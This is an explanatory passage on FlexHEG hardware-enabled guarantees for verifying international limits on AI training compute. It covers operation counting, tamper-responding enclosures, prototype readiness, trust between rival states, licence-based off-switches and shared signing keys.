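An accelerator may keep computing while it sends its results, so the log at the start of the transfer could be out of date by the time the last data leaves. The interlock can add an allowance for this extra computation to the log and stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeds that allowance. It would also hold back incoming data until the transfer ends.

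An owner could also save a half-trained model, remove its certificate and bring it back as ordinary outside data with a count of zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest admitting large amounts of outside data only after an auditor confirms where it came from or a long wait has passed. If the cap were 10²⁶ operations and the wait three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten consecutive runs, and the nine waits between them would total more than two years. Small amounts could enter freely, but the interlocks would record the running total.

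The count leaves out work that produced nothing the model used. If a model writes a thousand practice answers and the owner trains it only on the best hundred, the operations spent on the other nine hundred may not be counted, depending on which chips produced them. This omission matters more as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

The hardest part is reliably counting the computation on each chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the GPU's performance counters, the programs sent to it or its power draw. But the counters are part of a chip that the inspector may not trust, and power draw is an imprecise measure of computation.

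A stronger method would have the owner declare each operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor would then recompute randomly chosen parts of the results. To keep pace with one of a Blackwell GPU's 192 main computing units, it would need roughly 1/192 of the GPU's computing power, which is a lot for a security chip. A full record of the declarations from 100,000 accelerators would grow by about a gigabyte a second, so no single device could store it for long. Petrie and Aarne consider this method the project's most valuable research goal, but say it needs significant research first.

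### How the enclosure detects tampering

A tamper-responding enclosure typically has a fine conductor running back and forth through its walls, and a circuit continuously measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance. Drilling through a wall changes the reading, and the circuit can respond within milliseconds. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the circuit and sensors running when the power is off.

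Some designs need no battery because they calculate the secret key from the electrical properties of the wall. A hole changes those properties, so the key is lost. But calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to detect some attacks as they happen.

Erasing the keys stops an attacker from signing false reports but not from using the chip. To disable the chip, designers could add capacitors to existing accelerators and have the enclosure discharge them through the chip in a surge of voltage. They could also build thousands or millions of one-time switches into a new chip and have the enclosure trip them. A more experimental option is to burn the chip with a reactive material called nanothermite. With any of these, a false alarm would destroy an expensive processor.

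For decades, enclosures like this have protected cryptographic coprocessors, the small computers that banks and others use to guard their keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report, four devices on the market, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four. Researchers did extract a key from an older IBM model, but by exploiting its software rather than breaching its enclosure.

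That record is encouraging but may be weak evidence about attacks by states, which don't publish their successes. A hardware security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that researchers had broken every such security module they got hold of. Petrie and Aarne also think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They cannot estimate the cost per device, which may matter more because an owner who wants to train a large model in secret has to open thousands of enclosures, while a thief needs to open only one to steal a model.

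### Why accelerators are harder to enclose

Cryptographic coprocessors produce little heat, while an NVIDIA B200 GPU produces up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure's wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooling plate is inside, air or liquid has to cross the wall without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the chip. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside and transfer its heat to the wall.

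Accelerators in a cluster constantly exchange data, and someone could read or alter the traffic on any cable that leaves the enclosure, so the devices have to encrypt it. An enclosure around a whole rack would keep most of the cables inside and be quicker to develop, since it would not have to fit a particular chip. But one successful break-in would expose many GPUs.

A larger enclosure also makes repairs harder. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. Ideally nobody would open an enclosure after sealing it, so a sealed rack would need spare GPUs to replace those that fail. Spares are easier to use in an NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

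If the aim is only to leave evidence of tampering, seals and the cameras most data centres already have might be enough. Some Cold War seals turned out to be beatable, but it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

### Prototypes and readiness

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. They meant the proof of concept as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. The 2025 technical report mentions a prototype that measures power at high resolution, but gives no test results.

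Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could build a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their figures for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. In an essay published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, a FlexHEG co-author calls for a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, arguing that companies will not develop the technology in time by themselves. The programme would aim for a mature prototype, tested in realistic conditions, for industry to turn into a product.

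In April 2026, Ansari rated the feasibility of 20 ways to govern AI hardware, based on published research. The table gives some examples.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records, coarse power monitoring, on-site inspection |
| Near-term | Location checks by software, chip registers, attestation with commercial TEEs |
| Needs research and development | FlexHEG, operation counting on the chip, proof of training, hardware off-switches |
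| Speculative | Training runs that cannot start until several parties have signed |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. One study Ansari cites reported that on-chip mechanisms had no working prototypes. Another estimated that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the hardware would need four more years to become widespread. Ansari's maturity ratings may not reflect unpublished work, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Even so, given these ratings, FlexHEG is very unlikely to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, the date Petrie and Aarne had hoped for.

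Ansari also objects to the design itself, because a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure and nobody has worked out how much performance would drop if all of a chip's traffic passed through it. Petrie and Aarne's encryption figures cover only part of the performance question.

### Whether rival states could trust it

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues explain why states should hesitate to rely on security features inside AI chips:

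- Researchers keep finding flaws in such features. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology.
- Chip companies compete on speed and release dates, and rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products first.
- One state may not trust the companies that design and make another state's chips.
- Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

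Baker and colleagues propose separate monitoring devices as an alternative. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analogue sensors would record physical signals such as power draw. The inspector would compare both with the work the owner declared. Engineers could design these devices for security alone, fit them to existing servers and replace them if someone found a flaw. Both sides could also take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions.

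FlexHEG takes this approach, and Baker and colleagues list it as a kind of network tap. Their harshest criticisms therefore apply mainly to versions that rely on the accelerator's own circuits or firmware. But external devices have drawbacks too. A tap that sees all traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary parts, some of which come in the same package as the chip. Sensors can only estimate how much computation took place, so they could miss small violations. Precise monitoring might require one device per accelerator, which would mean millions of devices. An ordinary tap can't read encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key. FlexHEG avoids this because its guarantee processor does the encrypting.

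Each state will suspect monitoring hardware made in the other's factories. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Both processors would go into every enclosure, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then hide a violation by planting a flaw in its own processor, although either could sabotage the other's chips by making its processor disagree. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it an incentive to make them strong.

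### From monitoring to enforcement

A monitor can report a violation, but someone still has to act on the report. With licensing, the chip works only while it holds a valid licence, so it stops by itself if the authority refuses to renew the licence of an owner who breaks the rules. CIDER's timer controls small devices in the same way. Licences would also help when a state says that some of its chips are lost, because any that are really in a secret data centre would stop when their licences ran out.

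A licence check in one place gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of small checking circuits across the chip, each controlling some simple function that the chip cannot do without:

1. When the chip starts, each circuit's allowance is zero. The circuit generates a nonce and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence for that nonce, and the circuit checks the signature.
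3. If the licence is valid, the circuit adds to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the circuit stops its part of the chip.

An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the functions beside them. Even 10,000 circuits would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. The main version stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker has no key to extract. The authority must instead protect its own signing keys, because a thief who copied them could unlock every chip, and someone who destroyed all the copies would permanently disable every chip.

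### Who writes the rules and holds the keys

Whoever can update the guarantee processor's firmware decides what the chips may do. Aarne and Petrie propose dividing that power among a small group of major states or blocs, each with its own signing key:

1. The factory loads the group's public keys into every guarantee processor.
2. The processor accepts a new rule only if every member has signed it.
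3. Each update expires, for example after three months. The chip then locks unless its owner has installed a newer one.
4. If the members cannot agree on a new update, a majority can extend the current one.

Requiring every member's signature prevents the other members from, for example, slowing down the type of chip that one country uses most. The expiry date stops owners from keeping old rules. Without extensions, one member could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign, which would be especially dangerous if it had secretly freed its own chips from the restrictions.

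Choosing how many signatures an extension should require is difficult. If two of three members must sign, any two can make demands of the third by threatening to let the chips lock. If one signature is enough, a member could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. The group could also vote on new rules instead of requiring unanimity. If a rule needed seven votes out of ten, a state would need at least four votes to block it alone.

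To limit abuse, the design could let owners return their chips at any time to a basic set of rules, such as one that restricts only large clusters. But nobody could revoke those rules, so if someone found a flaw in them, owners could refuse the fix.

Ansari expects states that import chips to resist any system that lets the few chip-producing states, currently led by the United States, disable hardware remotely. Sharing the keys might ease this concern, but Ansari notes that nobody has implemented a detailed design for this. Aarne and Petrie reply that a version of FlexHEG used only for verification gives governments no new power to restrict anyone, since the owner always knows what is being proved and can refuse. They also argue that governments convinced of the danger will impose some oversight anyway, and that FlexHEG would make it less intrusive.

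The right to refuse is worth little if a treaty treats refusal as a sign of guilt, as Shavit proposes. Governments might also add FlexHEG to their existing controls instead of using it to replace them.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. Under enforcement, a state that secretly broke the restrictions on its own chips could veto any change to the rules, and its rivals would need time to break the restrictions on theirs. Under verification, the rivals could abandon the limits as soon as they caught the cheating.
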